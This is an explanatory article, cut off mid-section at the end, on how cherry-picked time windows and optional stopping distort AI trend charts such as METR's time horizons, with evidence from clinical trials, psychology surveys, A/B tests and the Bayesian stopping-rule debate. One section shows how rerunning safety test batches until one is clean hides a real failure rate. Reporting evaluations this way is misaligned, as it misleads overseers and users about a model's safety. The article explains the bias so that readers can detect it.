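# How selective time windows and optional stopping distort reported AI trends, and how to detect them

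## What are selective time windows and optional stopping?

In January 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published revised estimates of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete. That length has grown exponentially. A trend line through the estimates doubles about every 196 days if it starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. All three lines end with the same models, but they imply growth by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year, respectively.

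A reported trend's time window is the span from the first to the last date of the data it uses. A window is selective if someone chose it, knowingly or not, after seeing which result it gives. Optional stopping means deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at the results so far. Both problems are older than AI. Organisers who end a drug trial in the week when its results look best will tend to overstate the drug's effect. A temperature series that begins in an unusually hot year will tend to understate warming. AI charts are especially vulnerable because they rest on so few points. For example, METR's January revision covered 14 models, and METR counted 11 of them as state of the art.

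### Lines, noise and intervals

A trend line is the straight line that passes closest to a set of points. The usual method, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. Its slope is how much the measured quantity rises per unit of time. When a quantity grows exponentially, analysts plot its logarithm, because a constant doubling time then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

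Real points scatter around the trend line. In an AI chart, this residual noise comes from luck in the test runs, the particular tasks in the test, and differences between models unrelated to their release dates.

Noise alone can produce a slope. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and many researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If the analyst fixed the test in advance and its assumptions hold, that threshold gives a false positive 5% of the time when no effect exists. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 95% of many repetitions.

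An interval reflects only the uncertainty in what the analyst let vary. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found a doubling time of 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the tasks and test runs at random 10,000 times and refitting the line each time. The interval therefore reflects chance variation in the tasks and test runs, but not the choice of start year, which stayed the same in every refit.

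That omission matters more than some errors that get more attention. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by more than half.

### How AI trend charts get their points

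A typical chart of AI progress plots each model's score against its release date. Public argument about the speed of progress relies mostly on two scores.

METR's is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete with a given success rate, usually 50%. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks that range from a few seconds to many hours, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of the task. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates, including 26 of the 31 longest in the January suite.) Then the AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures:

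p = σ(β(log h − log t))

p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve gives β and h. The time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half, because the bracket is zero when t equals h and σ(0) is one half.

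The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest model in the January data, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. This does not mean that the model works alone for 320 minutes, because AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR kept the chart up to date. Single points on the chart are also not very precise. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one horizon, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon.

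Equal steps on this scale are not equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's data with a more flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In METR's January figures, an early GPT-4 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about two years later, has one of 60 minutes. Some of the fast growth in a window that starts in 2023 or 2024 therefore comes from models crossing an easy part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself.

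The other score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that most benchmarks, the field's standard tests, reach their ceiling within one to three years, so the ECI combines many of them into one scale. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* resembles METR's. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness of the curve. Unlike METR, Epoch AI doesn't time humans. It estimates all the capabilities and difficulties at once from the table of scores, treating a benchmark as hard if capable models do badly on it.

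The resulting numbers have no unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. A slope in points per year therefore means nothing on its own, though Epoch AI holds that a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. Old values can also shift a little when new models and benchmarks enter the calculation, so charts made months apart may show different scores for a model that nobody has retested. In theory, ten points are the same gain anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a critical essay from August 2026, compares this to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the size of a step, and the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115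 to 130.

Many charts fit a trend line only to models that set a record at release. This suits questions about the frontier, but it favours models that scored high by chance and leaves out those that scored low by chance. The set of tested models can also be incomplete. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited staff and skips some releases.

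### Start, stop and snapshot

Suppose that a company releases a model every six months, and that the time horizons of its first seven models are 2, 8, 8, 8, 32, 128 and 128 minutes. These numbers are invented. A least-squares line through all seven has a doubling time of exactly six months, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 9.5 months. Other treatments of the same series give other answers:

| Points in the line | Doubling time |
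| --- | --- |
| All seven models | 6.0 months |
| First four models | 10.0 months |
| Last four models | 4.3 months |
| Fourth to sixth model | 3.0 months |
| All seven, with the first three horizons halved | 4.9 months |

The fourth model reaches only 8 minutes, while the full line predicts about 18. A line that begins at this low point rises steeply, so the last four models show a doubling time of 4.3 months. An author could write "since the fourth model, progress has been much faster" using only correct numbers.

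Someone who published right after the fourth model would have reported ten months and perhaps a slowdown. AI trend charts seldom end for good, so each publication is a stop of its own, and behind it lies a stopping rule, stated or unstated: the rule that determines when data collection ends. An author who updates the chart when a new model lands above the line, and waits when one lands below it, has a stopping rule that favours steep lines. (Repeated looks at the data also push the false positive rate above its nominal 5%.)

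The result can be worse when an analyst chooses both ends of the window. The fourth, fifth and sixth models have horizons of 8, 32 and 128 minutes, which give a doubling time of three months, twice as fast as the full series. Because the points fit the line perfectly, a reader would see nothing suspicious in the chart. Fitting the last four models at least gives an interval wide enough to warn anyone who computes it, from a slight decline to a doubling every two months. METR printed an interval of 107 to 161 days with its doubling time since 2023 but none with its doubling time since 2024.

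The last row of the table keeps the same window but changes the benchmark snapshot, which is one version of a test, run with one setup on one set of models at one date. In this invented example, a new version of the test halves the horizons of the three oldest models and leaves the others unchanged, which shortens the doubling time by more than a month. Something similar happened when METR added and removed tasks in its January revision. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

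Switching to another benchmark can change the measured trend more than a revision can. For 2024 models, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on METR's own tasks and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. They suspect that the time estimates for SWE-bench Verified's easier problems are too short, which would exaggerate the growth.

A snapshot also depends on which models it includes. In *dprkay's Shortform* (November 2026), LessWrong user dprkay redrew a METR chart of Anthropic models with only public models, with only the largest models, and with no trend lines, to see how well the data fitted different accounts of progress. dprkay adds that this implies nothing bad on METR's part.

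### Deliberate, innocent and justified selection

P-hacking means trying several analyses or samples and reporting those that reach statistical significance. An analyst does the same with time windows by drawing a trend line from each possible start year and publishing the steepest. A window can also be selective when the analyst drew only one line, and *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) tries to explain how this happens.

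Gelman and Loken compare several ways a researcher can arrive at a test. The researcher may choose it before seeing the data, or may run many tests and report the best, which is called fishing. A common practice falls between these and feels honest to the researcher, who looks at the data, settles on a sensible analysis and runs only that one. But different data would have made a different analysis look sensible. Gelman and Loken write this as T(y; φ(y)), where the test T depends on the data y both directly and through φ, the analyst's choices about what to exclude and what to compare.

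In the invented series, an analyst sees that the horizons stay flat up to the fourth model and then rise sharply, so they draw one line starting at the fourth model. If the flat stretch had ended at the third model, they would have started the line there. The usual p-value for the slope assumes that the starting point would have been the same for any data, which is false here. In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they ran. A member of its committee replied in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* (2016) that the count is not enough, because a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have run on other data.

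Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses a p-value can be questioned about analyses they never did, because a p-value is by definition a statement about data that might have occurred. They grant that such criticism can seem unfair, and they say that forking paths hardly matter when effects are large and noise is low. The growth of time horizons is such an effect, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and no choice of window will hide it. A claim that growth sped up in a particular year is far more fragile, because it rests on the difference between two slopes, each estimated from only a handful of points.

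Some restrictions have a reason that does not depend on the result. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its older data because some were no longer available, some needed a different setup to run, and others had been far from the frontier on release. It also labels time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because its suite has too few tasks of that length, which is a sound reason to end a trend line there.

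Starting a trend line late can also be justified. Models from before 2023 can do little beyond single-step tasks of under a minute, so their horizons rest mostly on a separate set of very short tasks that METR built to measure them, and success rates jump at the boundary between those tasks and the longer ones. An analyst might reasonably leave these models out and say so. A late start can also be reasonable when an earlier trend has ended, for instance because developers changed how they train models, because a line fitted across the change would average two growth rates and describe neither period.

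A useful test is whether the analyst would have made the same cut if it had produced the opposite slope. A good reason for the cut does not fully settle this, because people more easily find good reasons for cuts whose results they have already seen. Even a justified cut narrows the claim from how fast AI improves to how fast it has improved since the change.

Reporting the trend over several time windows removes much of the problem. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run, and judged that progress in 2025 was probably somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

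## How does stopping at a good moment create false findings?

An analyst who tests repeatedly as data come in and stops at the first significant result has a false positive rate above the nominal 5%, even if each test is correct on its own. Stopping this way also makes real effects look larger than they are.

### Every look is another chance

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two AI models is safer, and that in truth they are equally safe. The evaluator gives both models the same prompts and counts only the prompts on which exactly one of them fails. Each counted prompt is then like a fair coin toss. If the first model fails on A of these prompts and the second on B, and n = A + B, the test statistic is

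z = (A − B) / √n

When the models are equally safe, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time, and the evaluator then calls the difference significant.

Suppose the first 100 counted prompts split 60 to 40. Then z = 20/10 = 2.0, just over the significance threshold. If the next 100 split evenly, the first model still has 20 more failures than the second, but z drops to 20/14.1 = 1.4. An evaluator who planned for 200 prompts would report no significant difference, but one who checked at 100 would already have stopped and reported that the second model is safer. In other runs, z is small at 100 and crosses the threshold at 200. An evaluator who checks at both points gets false positives from both kinds of run.

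If there is no effect, the difference between the two failure rates settles near zero as data accumulate, but z does not. The gap A − B typically grows in proportion to √n. Dividing by √n to compute z cancels that growth, so z stays about as large as before and keeps fluctuating for as long as the test runs.

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a real example from a trial of two drug combinations against lymphoma. Converted to z-scores, the results at five looks between January 1973 and October 1974 were 1.3, 1.0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.1. At the third look, tumours had shrunk in 45% of one group and 47% of the other. At the fifth, the figures were 34% and 53%, a significant difference by an ordinary test. Pocock called this result interesting but inconclusive because it came from the fifth look.

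The medical statistician Peter Armitage and his pupil Klim McPherson studied how large this problem is in papers of 1969 and 1971. McPherson then summarized the main figures in a two-page note for doctors in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (2025). The middle column below gives the false-positive rates that Pocock published for two equally good treatments, with a test at the 5% level at each of several equally spaced looks. The last column shows what the rate would be if every look used new data.

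| Looks | False positive rate | Rate with new data at every look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | practically 100% |

The middle column rises more slowly because successive looks share most of their data. If z is unremarkable after 900 observations, it will probably still be unremarkable after 1,000. The correlation between z at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the sample sizes, so it is 0.95 between 900 and 1,000 observations and 0.71 between 100 and 200.

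The same formula shows why the rate tends to 100%. The correlation between z at 100 observations and z at 10,000 is only 0.1, so each hundredfold increase in the data gives an almost fresh draw of z, with roughly a 5% chance of crossing the significance threshold. With unlimited data the number of draws is also unlimited, and one of them eventually crosses it. The law of the iterated logarithm makes this exact. The largest excursions of z grow like √(2 ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

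Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion. It is less of a worry at a strict threshold, even with unlimited looks, because the double logarithm grows extremely slowly. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who joked that to be reasonably sure of a result three standard errors from zero "one would need to go sampling for billions of years". But at the 5% level, five looks nearly triple the false positive rate.

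Modern simulations agree with the old calculations. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with 100 looks and got false positives 37.6% of the time, against 2.2% with an e-value method designed for repeated looks. A stricter threshold at each look also works, about 1% instead of 5% if there are to be ten. (Many Bayesian statisticians hold that the stopping rule should not affect how one reads the data, but they do not dispute these error rates.)

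Glancing at a running average and using it to decide whether to continue counts as a look at the data, even without a formal test. So does refitting a trend line after every model release and announcing an acceleration once the line seems steep enough.

### Peeking together with other choices

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed psychologists how much this matters. For each scenario, the paper generated 15,000 samples of random data with no real effect and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice would find at least one result with p below 0.05. The basic simulated experiment had two groups of 20 people.

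In the mildest form of peeking, the researcher tests after 20 people per group and, if the result is not significant, adds ten more per group and tests once more. This produces a false positive rate of 7.7%. The rate rises to 22.1% if the researcher starts with ten people per group, tests after adding each further person per group, and gives up at 50. Testing less often helps, but the rate is still 12.7% with a test after every 20 further people per group.

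They then added three other common practices. When there is no real effect, a researcher who measures two related outcomes and can report either one or their average still finds a significant result 9.5% of the time. The rate is 11.7% for one who can choose whether and how to account for participants' gender, and 12.6% for one who runs three conditions and may drop any of them. A researcher who uses all three practices, and also adds ten people per group when the first test is not significant, gets a false positive 60.7% of the time. Even at a significance threshold of 0.01, the rate for this combination was 21.5%.

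Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment, in which 20 students listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. They reported that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates (p = 0.040). Every statement in their short report was true, but the finding is certainly false, because a song cannot change anyone's birth date.

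According to the full account, which the researchers printed alongside the short version, there were 34 students and a third song. The researchers had asked the students roughly a dozen questions, including the square root of 100 and the age of each parent. They ran the analysis after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. The result depended on adjusting for the fathers' ages; without that adjustment, p was 0.33. A reader of the short version could not have discovered any of this by checking the statistics, because the statistics were correct.

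The 60.7% figure comes from one particular set-up in psychology and does not apply directly to AI trends, but the choices of start date, models, benchmark and publication day can add up in the same way.

Adding data after a disappointing first test also makes a researcher more likely to detect an effect that exists. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* notes that researchers often regard the practice as a legitimate way to gain power, the probability of detecting a real effect. *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* argues that this gain matters because the share of significant findings that are false depends on how many true effects researchers find as well as on how many false ones. That share therefore rises less than the false positive rate does. The argument is reasonable for a whole literature in which many of the tested effects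 are real, but it doesn't help a reader who must judge a single surprising claim without knowing how often its author checked the results.

### Real effects come out too large

Stopping at a good moment distorts the size of an effect even when the effect is real. Suppose the first of the two models really is less safe and accounts for 55% of the counted failures. After 100 counted prompts, the evaluator can declare it less safe only if its share is at least 60%, which happens about 18% of the time. An evaluator who stops there reports a share at least 10 points above an even split, which is at least twice the true difference of 5 points. After 400 counted prompts, a share of 55% is enough for significance, so an evaluator who stops then can report the correct share.

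Medical trials provide real data for testing this, because doctors sometimes end a trial early when the treatment seems to be working. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the protocol for a large review of such trials, warned that the decision to stop may come from catching the effect at a "random high". The completed review, *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010), compared 91 trials that were stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that were not.

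The comparison used relative risk, the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the truncated trials was 0.71 times that in the others, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.77. If the other trials show that a drug cuts deaths by 20%, a relative risk of 0.8, a truncated trial of the same drug will on average show 0.8 × 0.71 = 0.57, a cut of 43%. If the others show no benefit, the truncated trial will on average show a cut of 29%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the trials that were not truncated showed no significant benefit.

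The exaggeration was worst in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, such as deaths or heart attacks, which fits the arithmetic of the two models. Bassler and colleagues also found that a formal stopping rule made no difference to the exaggeration once they had allowed for the number of events. A good rule can hold the false positive rate at 5%, but the trial still stops when the estimate is high, so the estimate is too high on average.

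The comparison is arguably selective too, because trials that happened to hit a random high stopped early, and removing them leaves a comparison group with too few highs. That group will tend to understate the benefit, which makes the truncated trials' overestimate look larger. Bassler and colleagues also compared the truncated trials with all trials combined, including the truncated ones, and the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85. This is a much smaller bias, but it would still make a 20% reduction look like 32%. In a later review of the controversy, *Reflections on meta-analyses involving trials stopped early for benefit* (2013), Bassler, Montori and colleagues maintained that truncated trials overestimate effects on average, and that the error can be large when events are few. Truncated trials do seem to overestimate effects, but the size of the bias is less certain.

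An acceleration in an AI trend announced as soon as it becomes visible is probably smaller than announced, even if it is real. Because each chart has so few models, the overestimate should be closer to that in the small trials than in the large ones.

### How often do people stop this way?

Cancer researchers once commonly checked trial results repeatedly without a rule for when to stop. Pocock describes a survey of trials registered between 1972 and 1975, in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running, usually every four to six months. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. In 1998, 24 years after McPherson's note, American and European drug regulators endorsed designs that correct for repeated checks, according to Gluud and Thorlund.

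The best-known evidence from psychology is a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*. They wrote to 5,964 academic psychologists at major American universities and received 2,155 responses. They told some respondents that they would donate to a charity of the respondent's choice, and that more truthful answers, as measured by a scoring formula, would increase the donation. In that group, 58% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data, and 22.5% admitted to stopping early because they had found the result they were looking for. Without the incentive, the figures were 56% and 16%.

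Researchers who admitted to these practices mostly thought them defensible, rating them near 1.8 on average on a scale from 0 to 2. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) similarly recall that everyone knew such practices were wrong but considered them no worse than jaywalking, while their own simulations suggested they were more like bank robbery.

The survey can't show how much of the literature peeking has affected. Only 36% of the psychologists responded, and those who did reported only whether they had ever peeked, not how often. In a smaller survey by John and colleagues that included answer options for frequency, 64% of the admissions to various questionable practices were for "once or twice".

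Commercial A/B tests provide records of behaviour, which are better evidence than memories. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors and compares what they do. *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) uses daily data from 2014 on 2,101 such experiments, obtained from the testing platform Optimizely. The platform's dashboard made it easy to check results early and stop when they looked good. It showed the current confidence level at any time, required no end date, and by default labelled a version a "winner" when its chance of beating the original reached 95%, equivalent to 90% confidence in a two-sided test.

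To separate peeking from ordinary reasons for stopping, the researchers compared experiments just below a confidence threshold with experiments just above it. The two groups should be almost identical, so a jump in the stopping rate suggests that the threshold caused it. They estimated that 57% of experimenters whose results came near 90% confidence stopped because of that threshold. A December 2018 revision, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, put the figure at about 73%, this time for positive effects that reached 90% confidence.

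Peeking did less harm than these percentages suggest. Berman and colleagues measured the harm by the false discovery rate, the share of significant results for which there is no real effect. Among the peekers' experiments, it rose from 33% to 42%, or to 40% in the revised version. The rate was high even without peeking because roughly three quarters of the tested changes to web pages had no effect, and when real effects are rare, many significant results are false. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, a later analysis of 2,766 experiments, likewise attributes a false discovery rate of 18% to 25% at the 5% significance level mostly to the large share of changes with no effect, about 70%.

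Not every platform shows the problem. *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* examined 2,270 experiments by 242 firms on a different platform and found essentially no evidence of p-hacking, though its methods could have detected a modest amount. The paper suggests that firms may learn from experience and that their incentives differ from those of academics, since a firm that acts on a false result loses its own money. The evidence also differed, because Berman's team could follow each experiment day by day, while this study worked from the p-values. Still, it would be wrong to treat 57% or 73% as a general rate for people who can see their results early.

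Schimmack argues in *How Prevalent Is Dumb P-Hacking?* that peeking cannot be the main way researchers reach significance, because it is too much work. Even a researcher who keeps adding participants up to a total of 200 will usually not get a significant result if there is no effect. It takes less work to run several small studies and leave the failures unpublished, or to measure several outcomes and report the best.

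Schimmack backs this with data from the most cited articles of 71 social psychologists. If researchers had begun with tiny samples and stopped at the first success, there should be many very small studies. Instead, sample sizes cluster around 40, 80 and 100, as if researchers had followed rules of thumb. Larger studies also gave stronger evidence, which would be unexpected if researchers had merely continued until p fell below 0.05. Schimmack concludes that some peeking may have happened, though not at excessive levels. Other kinds of selection must also have affected the results, because 89% were significant even though Schimmack estimates that the studies had, on average, only a 26% chance of a significant result.

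Schimmack's argument is compatible with the survey, since most psychologists may have peeked at some point even if peeking did not cause most false findings. But the argument depends on the price of data. Recruiting another 50 people is expensive, while running another 50 prompts through a language model often is not.

### Rerunning a safety test until it is clean

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts of some dangerous kind. If an evaluator runs 50 such prompts chosen at random, the chance that the model passes all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

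If the batch contains a failure, the evaluator draws a fresh batch, and goes on until a batch is clean or five batches have failed. The chance that all five contain a failure is (1 − 0.364)⁵, about 10%. So the evaluator ends up with a clean batch 90% of the time, and can truthfully write that the model answered 50 randomly chosen prompts without a single failure. Other failure rates give the following results:

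| True failure rate | First batch is clean | One of up to five batches is clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 61% | 99% |
| 2% | 36% | 90% |
| 5% | 8% | 33% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

Reruns rarely make a very unsafe model look safe. They are most misleading when the model fails a few percent of the time, and a failure rate that low can still matter a great deal if the model has millions of users.

A single batch of 50 prompts with no failures is weak evidence, even when the evaluator planned it and ran no other. A model that fails 5.8% of prompts would produce such a batch one time in twenty, so the result rules out only failure rates above 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence. If the evaluator allows up to five attempts and stops at the first clean batch, the limit rises to 8.8%. A reader who sees only the clean batch cannot tell which limit applies.

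The discarded batches contain most of the information. Suppose the first three batches have one, two and one failures, and the fourth has none. Together they show 4 failures in 200 prompts, or 2%, which is the model's true failure rate. The published batch shows none in 50. If the evaluator had committed to running and reporting all 250 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures would have been 0.6%.

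These figures assume that the batches are independent. If the evaluator reruns the same 50 prompts and the model fails on the same ones each time, rerunning doesn't raise the chance of a false finding. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can fail on one run and pass on the next, and each rerun gives the evaluator another chance to stop at a favorable result.

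This can happen without any intent to mislead. After a failure, an evaluator may suspect a badly worded prompt or a mistake by the automatic grader, fix it and run a new batch. The suspicion may well be right. But people seldom check a batch with no reported failures for harmful answers that the grader missed, so testing tends to continue after a failure and end after a success.

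## Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the data arrive, and updates it:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the observed data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Its formula does not include when the researcher planned to stop. Many Bayesians therefore hold that researchers may check their results as often as they like and stop whenever they are satisfied, and that the problem with optional stopping lies in p-values. They are partly right, but how well a Bayes factor protects against optional stopping depends on the prior, and it does not correct for results that someone leaves out.

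### One set of data, two p-values

Suppose an AI model attempts a task 12 times, with 9 successes and 3 failures, and an evaluator asks whether its true success rate θ is above one half. The evaluator may have planned to make exactly 12 attempts or to stop at the third failure.

With 12 planned attempts, the probability of this result is 220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³, because there are 220 ways to place three failures among 12 attempts. If the evaluator stops at the third failure, the last attempt must be a failure, so there are only 55 ways and the probability is 55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³.

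The p-value is the chance of at least nine successes if θ is 50%. For 12 planned attempts it is 299/4,096, or 7.3%. For stopping at the third failure it is 67/2,048, or 3.3%, which matches the online textbook chapter *The likelihood principle*. Only the second plan makes the result significant at the 5% level. Under both plans, the data are 4.8 times as probable if θ is 75% as if it is 50%. This ratio, the Bayes factor, is the same because the constants 220 and 55 each cancel within their own plan's ratio.

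Statisticians call the probability of the observed data, as a function of θ, the likelihood. According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence that an experiment provides about θ, and likelihoods that differ only by a constant factor provide the same evidence. The stopping rule principle follows from it: the reason for ending an experiment should not affect conclusions about θ. Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, derive this by writing the probability of a series of observations as

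s(x₁, …, xₙ) × f(x₁ | θ) × … × f(xₙ | θ)

Here f is the probability of a single observation, and s is the probability that the experiment stops at observation n under the rule. Since s depends on the observations but not on θ, it cancels, as do the 220 and the 55.

### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

Berger and Wolpert tell of a scientist who brings a statistician 100 observations with z = 2.0. The statistician asks what the scientist would have done if the result had not been significant. The scientist would have taken another 100 observations, so the threshold at each look rises from 1.96 to 2.18 and the result is no longer significant. The scientist then collects the other 100 and reaches z = 2.2, which passes the new threshold. But there might have been a third batch if a grant had come through, so the statistician cannot judge the result until the funder decides.

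Ignoring the stopping rule removes this absurdity. In 1963, Francis Anscombe called sequential analysis "a hoax", and Edwards, Lindman and Savage, whom Berger and Wolpert quote, welcomed the freedom to collect data until one has proved the point, disproved it, or "run out of time, money, or patience".

Another of Berger and Wolpert's arguments uses a frequentist standard, average error over many repetitions. Suppose a coin toss decides between the two plans for testing the AI model, and the result is again 9 successes and 3 failures, with a failure last. The usual unbiased estimate of θ is 9/12 = 0.75 if the plan was to make 12 attempts, and 9/11 = 0.82 if it was to stop at the third failure. Whatever the true θ, an evaluator who lets the coin decide which estimate to report for this sequence would have a smaller average squared error by always reporting the midpoint of the two. The argument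 is sound, but it concerns estimates and does not settle how often a test may raise a false alarm.

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, defended the Bayesian position to psychologists with simulations. Half of the simulated experiments had no effect, and the other half had an effect drawn from the prior. Each experiment ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. Rouder then grouped experiments with similar final odds and checked how often each hypothesis was true. For example, experiments that ended at 3.5 to 1 for no effect should come from that hypothesis 3.5 times as often as from the other. The observed ratios matched the final odds, just as they did with a fixed sample size.

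### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

At a forum in 1959, Peter Armitage objected that people will be misled if they don't know that an investigator stopped on reaching a large enough departure from the hypothesis. Suppose the investigator samples until the 95% interval around the average excludes zero. This always happens eventually, even if the true value is zero, because z eventually crosses any fixed threshold. A Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats all real numbers alike, would compute the same interval and, if the true value is zero, give 95% probability to a range that excludes it. Berger and Wolpert concede that the investigator has honestly brought this Bayesian to believe in an effect. They answer that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist point of view, but this is unlikely to satisfy anyone who shares Armitage's worry.

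The philosopher Deborah Mayo takes the objection further. I. J. Good liked to joke that a user of significance tests can cheat by pretending to have a plane to catch, like a gambler who leaves the table when ahead. In *Who is allowed to cheat?*, Mayo (2013) recalls replying that users of significance tests must report the error rate of the whole procedure, whereas Bayesians are allowed to cheat because they may ignore the stopping rule. In Mayo's view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. Someone who checks after every observation and reaches 1.96 at the 169th has not run such a test, because by Pocock's figures the chance of a false positive by then is well over a third. Mayo considers this chance a property of the test, whatever the investigator was thinking.

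This answers the charge that frequentists rely on the investigator's private intentions when the investigator actually checked 169 times. It is less convincing for the scientist with the grant, whose third batch never existed. Experts have also changed their minds about the stopping rule principle. Leonard Savage learned it from George Barnard in 1952 and thought it scandalously wrong, but later found it obviously right. Barnard had given it up by the time of the 1959 forum.

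### What a proper prior guarantees

Bayesians also have a mathematical reply. Suppose an experimenter plans to stop once the data are at least 19 times as probable under "effect" as under "no effect". With even prior odds, that leaves "no effect" a probability of at most 5%. Every data set that triggers the stop is at least 19 times as probable under "effect". The probabilities of all these data sets under "effect" add up to at most 1, so under "no effect" they add up to at most 1/19, or 5.3%. If there is no effect, the experimenter therefore has at least a 94.7% chance of sampling forever without reaching the goal. In general, the chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of k against a true hypothesis is at most 1/k. (E-values build on the same inequality.)

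Rouder's prior shows how this works. Under "effect", the true mean, in standard deviations, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. After n observations the Bayes factor is

exp(z²n / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1)

| Observations | Odds when z = 2, from even prior odds | z needed for 19 to 1 in favour of an effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.9 to 1 for an effect | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.4 to 1 against | 3.3 |
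| 10,000 | 14 to 1 against | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 135 to 1 against | 4.4 |

The same z is weaker evidence in a larger sample, because a real effect of ordinary size would have produced a much larger z. The z needed for 19 to 1 grows roughly like √(ln n), where n is the sample size, while the largest chance excursions of z grow only like √(2 ln ln n), so z will probably never reach the threshold by chance alone.

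The guarantee holds only if the prior is proper, meaning that its probabilities add up to 1, and gives "no effect" a positive probability. Armitage's flat prior fails both conditions because its total is infinite and it gives no positive probability to any single value, including zero. Berger and Wolpert recommend giving zero some prior probability if the experimenter's behaviour suggests that the effect could plausibly be zero, and they note that this changes the conclusions strikingly.

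### Priors that lose the protection

Rouder drew the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. Few researchers believe their priors that literally. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, examined what happens with the default priors that most people use. (By the time a journal published the paper in 2020, the title had softened to *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*.)

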